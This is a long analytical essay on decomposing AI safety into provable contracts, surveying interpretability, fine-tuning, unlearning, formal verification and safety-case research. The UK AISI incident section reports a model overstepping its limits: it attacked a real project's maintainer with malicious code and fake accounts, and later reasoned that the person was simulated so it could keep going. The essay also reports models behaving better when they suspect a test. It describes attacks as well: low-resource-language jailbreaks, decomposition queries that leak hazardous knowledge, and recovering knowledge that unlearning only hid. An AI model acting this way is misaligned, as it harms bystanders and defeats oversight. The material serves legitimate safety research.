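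Self-repair doesn't always happen. When Yu and colleagues switched off a refusal circuit, no other part of the model took over. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). For many heads in later layers, other parts of the model made up for some of the loss, but not all of it. Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain this.

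Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one mechanism does, and that it is already at work before anyone removes anything. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal λ from those neurons, where 1 is normal, 0 means no difference between true and false statements, and −1 is the reverse of normal. They then measured how much another direction further along contributed to the correct verdict, and found roughly a straight line:

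E(λ) = own + γλ.

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −2. In the intact model, this direction contributes −1.5, so it works against the verdict, mostly because of the signal. Removing the signal changes the contribution to +0.5. An observer who sees only the ablation would mistake this for a backup switching on.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. They chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for models in general. They could also partly predict the size of a slope from the weights alone. This is encouraging for contracts, because a contract could describe a component that responds regularly to its input. But the contract has to describe the whole line, because the figure of −1.5 is true only while the rest of the model is intact. The line itself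 is a statistical fit that holds only within the normal range of the signal.

How well a model compensates for a disabled part can also depend on the model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six models from one family, trained on the same data in the same order. They disabled attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the text, then compared how much of an equal half-point loss each model restored. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, restored all of it and slightly more. The largest, with 12 billion, restored about a quarter. If the trend continues, ablation would mislead less in frontier models, but the study covers only one circuit and no models near that size. It does show that a result about backup in a small model can't be assumed to hold in a larger one.

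### The same request in another language

*Minionese* tests three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. It groups the languages into four tiers by how much training text exists for each. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the translated requests in the languages with the most text, and more than 70% in the two tiers with the least. A failure here is any reply that a classifier did not label as a refusal, so some of these replies may have been useless to an attacker. For all three models, the sharpest change came between the second and third tiers.

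The study also found that probes on the models' activations could tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the first three tiers, with an AUC of at least 0.85. But in the third tier, the activations often didn't reach far enough along the refusal direction, which came from English prompts. In a few of the least-covered languages, the probes did little better than chance in the late layers. So there seem to be two failures, one where the information about harm is present but does not lead to a refusal, and one where most of that information is missing.

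*Minionese* describes the first failure as the model recognizing harm without acting on it. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because the researchers trained a new probe for each language. Such a probe can learn any difference between the two sets of prompts in that language, such as particular words, so its success doesn't show that the model computes the same judgment of harm in Turkish as in English.

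In the two-step model of refusal, some of these requests would violate the contract for part 1, as adversarial suffixes do, while the contract for part 2 could still hold. A developer might write a separate contract for each language, but refusals also became less frequent when a prompt mixed two languages, so the developer would need contracts for mixed-language prompts too.

### When the weights change

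Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrow task. This can change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security holes and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

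In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The answers contained the same code, but the resulting model showed no such broad change. The apparent purpose of the code, as well as the code itself, evidently affected what the model learned. A developer who inspected only the answers in the two datasets would not have found the difference.

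A very small change to the weights can produce the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training a single rank-one adapter, which adds a multiple of one fixed pattern to one of the model's many weight matrices. If someone had proved a contract for every layer of that model beforehand, all but one of the contracts would still be true after the fine-tuning, but the guarantee for the whole model would no longer hold.

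Decomposition would also help here, because the developer would know which contract to prove again. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes weights in every layer, so the developer would usually have to prove all the contracts again. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study from the same year, found that training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behavior. So the damage can be reversible, but someone has to notice it first, and a proof about the old weights wouldn't help them do that.

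*Minionese* cites an earlier study in which fine-tuning a model in a poorly covered language weakened its refusals, even though the text was harmless. Another study it cites found that safety damage from fine-tuning in one language spreads to other languages through only about 20% of the model's parameters.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests what frontier models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute runs these tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In one of these tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was told to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It submitted malicious code to an unrelated, real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer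 into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation without internet access. On long tasks, software regularly has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 carry on with the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

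Mythos 5's answers improved as the researchers added information. With about four additions, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. Only an extra section telling it not to attack made a large difference, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true attack rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

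Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in just three models.

The gap has at least two possible explanations. A model may not make the judgment at all while working on a task. This fits the written reasoning, where explicit thoughts about real harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model. Or it may consider the question and reach the convenient answer. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the person was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues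 listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks causes it, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence for that cause as indirect.

The contract "when asked, the model correctly says whether an action is harmful" covers only one kind of prompt. A guarantee about actions also needs a reliable link between that judgment and what the model does, and these replays show that training had not produced one. A developer could try to build the link in ordinary software that asks the model about every action beforehand and blocks the action if the model says it is harmful, but that software would probably have let this attack through. With the original summary, before the researchers added anything, Mythos 5 failed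 to give the right answer more than half the time.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to raise the possibility that the scenario was an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Their low rates of malicious behavior may therefore hold only in settings that resemble a test, and the experiment can't show whether this or better alignment explains them.

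### Two safe agents and a forbidden outcome

Software increasingly combines several models and tools, and the combination can be unsafe even when each of them is safe alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a theorem about this.

Spera represents a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule names some capabilities that together produce a new one. A system can reach the capabilities it starts with and any others it can produce by applying the rules repeatedly. It is safe if none of these is on a list of forbidden capabilities.

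Two systems that are each safe can be unsafe when combined, as a simple example proves. Suppose the only rule is that A and B together produce F, and F is forbidden. Agent 1 can obtain only A, so it cannot produce F and is safe. Agent 2 can obtain only B and is safe for the same reason. Together they can obtain both A and B, and so produce F.

Spera also notes that this can't happen if every rule has a single requirement. In that case, one of the pair could reach alone anything they can reach together, so separate checks are enough. In a sample of 900 recorded tasks in which AI agents used several tools, 42.6% involved a step with joint requirements. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that joint requirements are common, but it doesn't show that dangerous ones are.

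The mathematics is not new, as Spera says, and security engineers have long known that two harmless permissions can be dangerous together. The theorem doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that any architecture which checks components separately lacks a guarantee for the whole, and that better component design can't repair this. It refutes one rule of inference, from "neither agent can reach F alone" to "the two can't reach F together". Contracts don't rely on that rule. If agent 1 guarantees that it never obtains A, and agent 2 guarantees the same, someone can check each guarantee separately, and together they rule out F. The example shows that "can't reach F alone" was the wrong requirement for each agent. Someone has to start from the joint requirement and work out what each part must guarantee.

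Within Spera's model, this joint analysis is also fast, because the time to compute everything a combined system can reach grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list. Adding capabilities never makes an unsafe set safe, so if everything in use passes one check together, every smaller combination is safe too. A system of twenty tools that passes doesn't need separate tests of its 1,140 possible trios.

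The check needs little computation, but it relies on three assumptions. The first two are that agents never lose a capability and that combined agents share everything. Both err on the side of caution, because real permissions expire and real agents can keep things from each other. The third is far more demanding, because it requires a complete list of rules, including every way in which harmless capabilities add up to a forbidden one. If a rule is missing, the check can pass a combination that reaches a forbidden capability. Such a list may be feasible for a company's internal permissions. For everything that people could do with a language model's output, it would amount to a specification of "hazardous", which nobody has.

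### Harm spread over several answers

A single model's answers can each be safe alone but unsafe in combination. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, distinguish an attacker who tries to force a forbidden reply from one who asks only permissible questions and infers the forbidden knowledge from the replies. A model that refuses every hazardous request stops the first attacker but may not stop the second.

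Their measure of harm is what the attacker learns. If p is the attacker's confidence in the right answer to a hazardous question before the conversation, and q is the confidence afterwards, the leak is

q × log(q / p).

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a rise from 25% to 90% gives about 1.15 with natural logarithms. In experiments, small models questioned larger ones that had safety training and filters. The small models learned more by asking permissible questions than by using a common jailbreaking method, and they triggered the filters less often.

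Adding up limits on how much each answer leaks doesn't limit the total leak if those limits ignore earlier answers. Suppose the secret is the digit 7. One answer reveals a random digit, 4. Another reveals the digit that has to be added to 4 to get the secret, which is 3 (counting starts again from 0 after 9). Each answer alone leaks nothing, because it is equally likely to be any digit whatever the secret is, but anyone who sees both can add them to get the secret.

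Information theory does have a composition rule for this case, called the chain rule. For a secret S and two answers, it says

I(S; answer 1 and answer 2) = I(S; answer 1) + I(S; answer 2, given answer 1),

where I is the average amount of information about S. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is about 3.3 bits, which is the whole digit. If every answer leaks at most ε given all the answers before it, then k answers leak at most kε. So a guarantee is possible, but it needs a bound on each answer in light of the whole history, as well as a limit on the number of answers. The relevant history includes what the person has learned from other accounts, other models and the library.

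Glukhov and colleagues define a guarantee of this type, which bounds the expected leak over a limited number of queries, and argue that it always makes the model somewhat less useful. The facts that would help an attacker also help students, doctors and engineers. A model that withholds these facts, or gives vaguer answers to stay within the bound, does so for everyone.

### Writing the surroundings into the contract

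In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue from cases like these that whether an output is safe depends largely on its context, and that defenses against misuse should therefore be placed mainly outside the model. One of their examples is a request for a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish marketing from phishing, because the difference lies in who sends the email and what it links to.

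This seems right for the email. No proof about the model could separate the two uses, because the prompt and the reply can be identical in both. The argument is weaker where an output would be dangerous in nearly anyone's hands. It is weaker still where the model itself acts, as in the UK AISI incident, because how a model behaves in given surroundings is a property of the model. The open internet connection made that attack possible, but Mythos 5 also had information that should have stopped it, and in the replays other models attacked less often in the same surroundings.

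A possible reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a contract's assumptions can include users, languages or network connections. Safety would then be a property of a model together with its stated surroundings, much as an engineer rates a bridge for a stated load. But the guarantee would hold only if someone made each assumption true.

| Assumption | How a developer could enforce it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
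| The weights are the ones in the proof | Compare a digital fingerprint of the file | A new proof after each round of training |
| The model can't reach the internet | Ordinary software around the model | No browsing and no online tools |
| The prompt is in a covered language | A language detector, which makes errors | Worse service for speakers of other languages |
| The user has a legitimate purpose | Identity checks and professional licenses | Less privacy, and many honest users turned away |
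| Nobody combines answers from several sources | No complete method | Query limits that also restrict honest users |

Engineers can support the first two assumptions, because they know how to check a file and cut off a network, and a proof about ordinary software is feasible. The language detector is another learned component and would need its own contract that also covers prompts that mix languages. The last two assumptions depend on facts about people that no software can fully observe.

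A contract with weaker assumptions applies in more settings but is harder to prove, because the analysis must cover everything those settings allow. Stronger assumptions make the proof easier but leave the operator to ensure that they hold. This is reasonable for a network connection, which the operator controls, but it gives no protection when an attacker controls whether the assumption holds. For example, an attacker with two accounts can violate a contract's assumption that no one will split a request between accounts.

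## Can models be built so that safety does come apart?

So far, researchers have looked for separable parts in models that already exist. Engineers in other fields usually decide what the parts will be before they build a system, and they choose parts they can reason about. Developers of language models could do something similar by changing training so that particular knowledge or rules end up in known places, or by moving some safety decisions out of the model into ordinary software.

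### Closing pathways before proving anything

Aircraft designers start by limiting how parts can affect one another. As Rushby (2011) explains in *Composing Safe Systems*, the autopilot and the flight management system traditionally had separate computers that exchanged messages. A faulty autopilot could send bad data, but it couldn't stop the other system from calculating. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers, where a faulty program might overwrite another program's memory or take all the processor time. Designers prevent this with partitioning, a small layer of trusted software that keeps the programs as separate as if each had its own machine.

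In the two-step model of refusal, the hardest item to supply was a proof that no other route leads to the harmful answer. Partitioning provides this kind of proof, because it removes every route the designers didn't intend. But Rushby points out that partitioning alone guarantees only that information does not flow between certain parts. Suppose a system holds secret files and has an unclassified output. Partitioning can ensure that everything going from the files to the output passes through a program meant to remove the secrets, but it can't ensure that the program removes all of them.

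A standard transformer has almost no partitions, but several training methods try to introduce some.

### Training with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each MLP neuron reads and can change every number in the residual stream. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small transformers that lack nearly all of these connections. They set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

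Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuits behind simple tasks in Python code. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the error on the task below a set level. They removed a unit by fixing it at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

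Understanding a circuit this well can also show where it will fail. Another circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that it detects an open bracket only when this average is above 0.05. One open bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, but one among 100 gives 0.01, so the circuit misses the bracket in the longer text. Gao and colleagues used this weakness to predict inputs on which the model would fail. A contract for the circuit would need to limit the length of the text, and someone who understands the circuit can work out that limit in advance.

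The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The tasks they studied involve details of code, such as quotation marks and brackets. It is an open question whether refusing a hazardous request, which depends on far more knowledge, would also have a small circuit in a sparse model.

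### Sending chosen text to chosen weights

Another approach accepts that most of the model will be hard to read and controls only where certain knowledge is stored. In each training step, software calculates a gradient g for every weight w, which shows how a small change in the weight would affect the prediction error. It then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a factor m to this update:

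w ← w − η · m · g

Here η is the step size, and m is 1 if the current text is allowed to change this weight and 0 if it isn't. In ordinary training, m is always 1. If m is 0 for all but a few neurons whenever the text is about virology, only those neurons can learn the virology, and the developer can delete them afterwards. Cloud and colleagues tried this in language models with up to about 700 million parameters.

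Labels are never perfect, so some virology text will reach the model unlabeled. Cloud and colleagues found that the chosen neurons tend to absorb part of it. Once these neurons can predict virology text, they reduce the error on unlabeled examples too, so the other weights have less to learn from them.

A successor, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, presents a method meant to confine dangerous knowledge to a removable subset of the parameters. The researchers used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took about seven times as much retraining as restoring knowledge removed by a standard method applied after training. When the labels were imperfect, the new method also removed the target knowledge with less loss of general ability than leaving the labeled texts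 out of training did.

The latest version is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which AE Studio developed with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer, divided into one module per sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module changes. One experiment used separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be switched on or off, so a single training run produces 2^4 = 16 versions of the model. For example, a hospital laboratory could get a version that includes the virology module, which could be switched off in the public version.

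The researchers compared GRAM with data filtering, which trains a separate model without the sensitive texts. GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as never training on the subject, with no loss of general performance. When the researchers retrained the model on a small amount of harmful material, the ability was about as hard to restore as it was with filtering. The difference between having a module on and off also grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models. But Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model, and the tests measured how well the models predict text, not what they can help someone do.

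Gradient routing can support a guarantee under strict conditions. Suppose the virology module is off whenever the model trains on general text, and the general weights are frozen whenever it trains on virology. Then, by induction over the training steps, the general weights end up exactly as they would in a run that skipped the labeled virology texts. This guarantees that no information flows from those texts to the general weights, which is the type of guarantee Rushby says partitioning can provide by itself.

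The guarantee covers only texts labeled as virology, so the general weights can still learn from a virology text with the wrong label. Absorption could reduce that problem, but only if the module stays on while the model trains on unlabeled text. The module's output then affects how the general weights change, so a developer who wants this protection against labeling errors loses the exact guarantee.

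Anthropic also says that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. A capable model without the module might work out some of the missing virology from general biology, or read it in a paper that the user pastes into the prompt. The approach also needs a distinct body of text to route. Virology plausibly has one, but deception doesn't, because a model learns about deception from novels, history and ordinary conversation, and needs to understand it to make sense of them.

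### Knowledge that is hidden but not gone

A developer can't route the training of a finished model, so the usual option is unlearning, which is further training meant to erase an ability. But a model can retain an ability that no longer shows up in tests. In GRAM's tests, a small amount of retraining restored what unlearning had suppressed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a series of studies in which unlearning failed after a few steps of training on harmful material.

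In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget hacking knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. In the usual test, the model picks a letter from A to D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also left out the letters and compared the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each answer. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

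The knowledge was hidden in two ways. Some methods had in effect installed a trigger, so that text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's internal calculations. These methods produced the lowest scores on the usual test, so a developer choosing by that score would have preferred them. For two of them, K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap removed a single direction along which the unlearned models' activations had shifted. The share of questions for which the models ranked the right answer first then rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

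Other methods let the model compute the answer but suppressed it near the output. They did this partly by strengthening neurons that are active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50 and in one case by a factor of hundreds. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to make some of the right answers rank first again.

Ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is much easier than writing a working attack, so these results don't show that the models kept all their hacking ability. Changing neurons also requires access to the weights, though prompts may be enough in some cases. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a controlled study in which models seemed to have forgotten less when tested with changed questions and strategic prompts than on the standard tests.

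A developer who claims that a part is gone has to rule out every way of recovering the knowledge, and a low test score rules out only one. A better test trains the unlearned model and a model that never learned the subject on the same material, then compares how many examples each needs. Suppose the model that never learned the subject needs 1,000 examples to reach a certain score on hacking questions. If the unlearned model needs only 50, most of the knowledge was probably still there. If it also needs 1,000, unlearning did about as well as it could, because nothing can stop an attacker with the weights from teaching the model the subject again. GRAM did about as well as filtering in a comparison of this kind, but the result depends on the retraining method, and a better method might recover the knowledge from fewer examples.

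The test also has to use facts that the retraining examples don't reveal. In a 2024 study that 新智元 describes, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then asked about a second set that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so those answers must still have been in the weights.

### Separate rules as separate tokens

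Deleting knowledge doesn't help with rules that vary between users, such as a ban on gambling advice for children. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) give each rule its own removable part. They leave the weights of a finished model unchanged and train up to five vectors, called control tokens, for each rule. To apply a rule, software puts its vectors in front of the user's prompt as if they were words. For Llama-3.1-8B, five control tokens amount to about 20,000 numbers, compared with eight billion in the model.

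The tests covered rules on addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, using requests that ordinary models answer. With five tokens per rule, Llama-3.1-8B refused at least 99.8% of the requests it should have refused, whether one rule was active or four. It wrongly refused 4.3% of other requests with one rule active and 1.8% with four. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. Removing the tokens restores the original model exactly, because its weights never changed.

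However, the rules work together only because Peng and colleagues trained them together. When they trained each rule separately and then combined them, the refusal rate was far lower, apparently around 50% with two rules and 33% with three. One would expect those rates if a single rule suppressed the others, and Peng and colleagues do describe one token dominating the rest. So two rules that each passed their own test could fail when combined, even though neither had changed.

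Joint training fixed this for the combinations in the experiment. Five rules have 31 possible combinations, but 20 rules have more than a million. To limit the amount of training, Peng and colleagues gave each size of combination a fixed training budget and divided it among the combinations of that size. They also found that they could add one or two rules later without retraining the old ones, and refusals stayed above 99%. This is useful evidence that trained parts can combine well, but the tests used ordinary requests. Even if the model had correctly refused all 500 rule-related requests in the test set, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.6%, and that bound wouldn't apply to someone trying to get around the rules.

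### Proving the software around the model

The other route is to leave the model as it is and prove things about the conventional software around it. Until recently, this took too much work to be practical for most software. Researchers needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel that had taken about two person-years to build. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

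*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem did this. Many libraries come with a fuzz harness, a short program that passes random data to the library to look for crashes. Theorem's tools combine the harness and the library into one program and generate a mathematical statement that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without memory errors or failed checks. Claude then writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the theorem prover Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the statement for the repaired version. The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs.

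Nobody has to trust Claude or read the proofs, but people do have to trust three other things. Rocq and the computer it runs on must work correctly. The mathematical model of the processor and operating system must match the real ones, and it covers only single-threaded programs on one type of processor, RISC-V. The harness must express what people want from the library.

Lim and colleagues give an example of a harness that misses a bug. A library reads data from a file in pieces, and the harness opens a file, reads once and closes it. The proof that this sequence never crashes is correct, but it doesn't cover a second read. The library compares each request with the size of the whole file instead of with what remains, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file makes the library read 16 bytes past the end.

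This could affect much of the code. In 29 of the libraries with published proofs, the fuzz harnesses call only 22.1% of the available functions on average. Lim and colleagues wrote new harnesses that allow any permitted sequence of calls and reach 89.3% of the functions. They released these harnesses as a challenge, since proofs for them are harder and must cover sequences of any length. Even conventional code therefore has the specification problem, though people can at least write a better specification for it once they notice the gap.

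Other groups soon extended the method. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved in *AlphaProof Code* that the software library behind the Signal messaging app has key security properties, such as keeping earlier messages secret if an attacker later steals a key. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions, but that is roughly 1/250 as much to review as the proof itself.

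### Which safety properties these proofs reach

A developer could use such proofs to partition the system around a language model. For example, the software could send every reply through a classifier before the user sees it. A proof could show that no reply bypasses the classifier, whatever the model does. As with Rushby's program for removing secrets, someone would still need to show that the classifier classifies replies correctly.

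| Safety property | What a proof about the software can establish | What still depends on an unproved model |
|---|---|---|
| An agent never connects to an unapproved server | The whole property | Nothing |
| An agent changes only the files it has permission to change | The whole property | Whether the changes are harmful |
| Users see only replies that the classifier approved | The whole property | Whether the classifier recognizes harmful replies |
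| The system never gives hazardous assistance | That the software blocks every reply the classifier flags | Whether it flags every hazardous reply |
| The system never deceives | That the log of its actions is complete and unaltered | Whether what it tells people matches what it knows |

The guarantees in the first three rows hold even if the language model is trying to break them, provided the real hardware behaves as the proof's model says. A proved limit on connections would have prevented Mythos 5's attack on an outside software project, whether or not the model understood that a real person was affected. But a coding agent often has to submit code to outside projects to be useful, and once the software permits that, the proof can't be used to tell a repair from an attack.

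Having two copies of a model check each other is unlikely to strengthen the last two rows much. Aircraft use this arrangement for processors. Two identical ones do the same calculation, and the system shuts down if they disagree. Rushby used automated analysis to find the assumptions this needs. One is that if both processors fail, they give different wrong answers. This is reasonable for random hardware faults, which rarely affect both processors in the same way, but not for two copies of a language model, because a prompt that makes one copy fail will usually make the other fail in the same way.

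Rushby's analysis also found a less obvious problem. The part that distributes the input can send two different wrong inputs, and the processors can happen to compute the same result from both. Comparing the inputs as well as the outputs solves this. So automated analysis can improve the design of the surrounding software before anyone builds it, even if the model inside remains unproved.

### Should safety depend on the model at all?

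Some researchers want to go much further and make proof a condition for using powerful AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an advanced AI should supply a proof with whatever it builds, and that a simple checker should reject anything without a valid one, so that people don't have to trust the AI's intentions. They also suggest using AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as verifiable conventional code. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces evidence that the AI meets the specification within that model.

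Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world, so a theorem about a machine holds for the real machine only as far as the mathematical model describes it correctly. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases or large-scale manipulation, nobody has an accurate enough model of human bodies or societies. Even with such a model, a proof would need precise data about the current state of the world, which nobody can collect.

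The 2026 proofs answer the objection that verifying real software takes too much expert labor, but not Dickson's objection, because they concern code whose behavior a short set of rules describes almost completely. Even for such code, the model can fail to match the machine. In an attack known as Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells so often that neighboring cells change their values, which no ordinary model of a processor allows.

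Omohundro replied that designers should build systems whose safety can be proved. For example, nobody can prove how long a program will take to search for the solution to a logic puzzle, but a designer can add a time limit and a safe action for when the time runs out, and then prove that the program always finishes in time. Safety then doesn't depend on how long the search would take. When an assumption can't be proved, Omohundro suggests stating it openly as an axiom, as cryptographers do when they assume that certain calculations are hard to reverse. Omohundro concedes that this is risky if an adversary can make an axiom false.

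This reply works well for the rows of the table that a software proof covers completely, and it also works when a model's output has a precise specification. If Claude writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, it's enough that the proof passes the checker. It doesn't matter how Claude found them or whether it had other aims. The guarantee is about the output, so nobody needs to decompose the model.

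A checker works much less well for advice in ordinary language. It can't confirm that an answer about a pathogen gives no help to an attacker, because that would require a specification of "hazardous", which nobody has. Omohundro also argues that competent programmers already have an informal reason to believe their code is correct, and that a formal proof is usually only 4 to 10 times as long as the informal one. But nobody has an informal proof of a trained network's refusals that an AI could expand into a formal one. Omohundro holds that developers shouldn't expose the public to a system unless they can prove limits on its safety risks. Applied strictly, that would rule out today's general-purpose chatbots and leave only systems whose outputs or actions a checker can verify.

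## What assurance does a partial decomposition give?

Developers release general-purpose models that nobody can prove safe, so they have to justify each release in some other way. In industries where failures can kill people, companies often do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases for frontier models, on the premise that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release.

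### From a top claim down to the evidence

The author of a safety case starts with one top claim, divides it into subclaims, and keeps dividing until each subclaim rests on evidence that a reviewer can inspect. For a public chatbot, the top claim might be that the model and its safeguards add no more than an agreed amount to the risk of a biological attack. Four subclaims could support it:

- The model refuses nearly all requests for hazardous help with biology. The evidence is a large set of test prompts.
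- A separate classifier flags nearly all the hazardous replies that the model does write. The evidence is another set of tests.
- The software shows users only replies that the classifier has approved. The evidence is a machine-checked proof.
- Users have no other way to get hazardous help from the system. The evidence is a review by experts and a period in which hired attackers looked for one.

A safety case resembles a decomposition with contracts, but its subclaims don't logically entail the top claim. A reviewer judges whether they make the top claim likely enough, and one discovery can reverse that judgment, whereas no later discovery can undo the step from premises to conclusion in a proof. Suppose someone shows that users can piece together a dangerous method from permitted answers. The fourth subclaim is then false, and the top claim is no longer supported, even though the other three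 subclaims are unaffected.

A safety case doesn't need to be a proof, so it can combine partial results of different strength, such as a proof about the software and test results for the classifier.

### What OpenAI asks for before a training run

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had already paused this training on its latest models for two weeks and had put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

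*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists what the documentation should cover. The first is the training itself. Developers should check the training data and the graders, repair tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and track whether the model notices that it is being tested and adjusts its behavior. The second is containment, including several layers of security around the model's working environment and records of its actions that nobody can alter. The third is monitoring that catches a high share of the known types of misbehavior. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run should stop automatically.

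Under the guidelines, a team member who didn't write the safety case also looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk separately, and presents the findings in a dissent report that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The developer should also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability.

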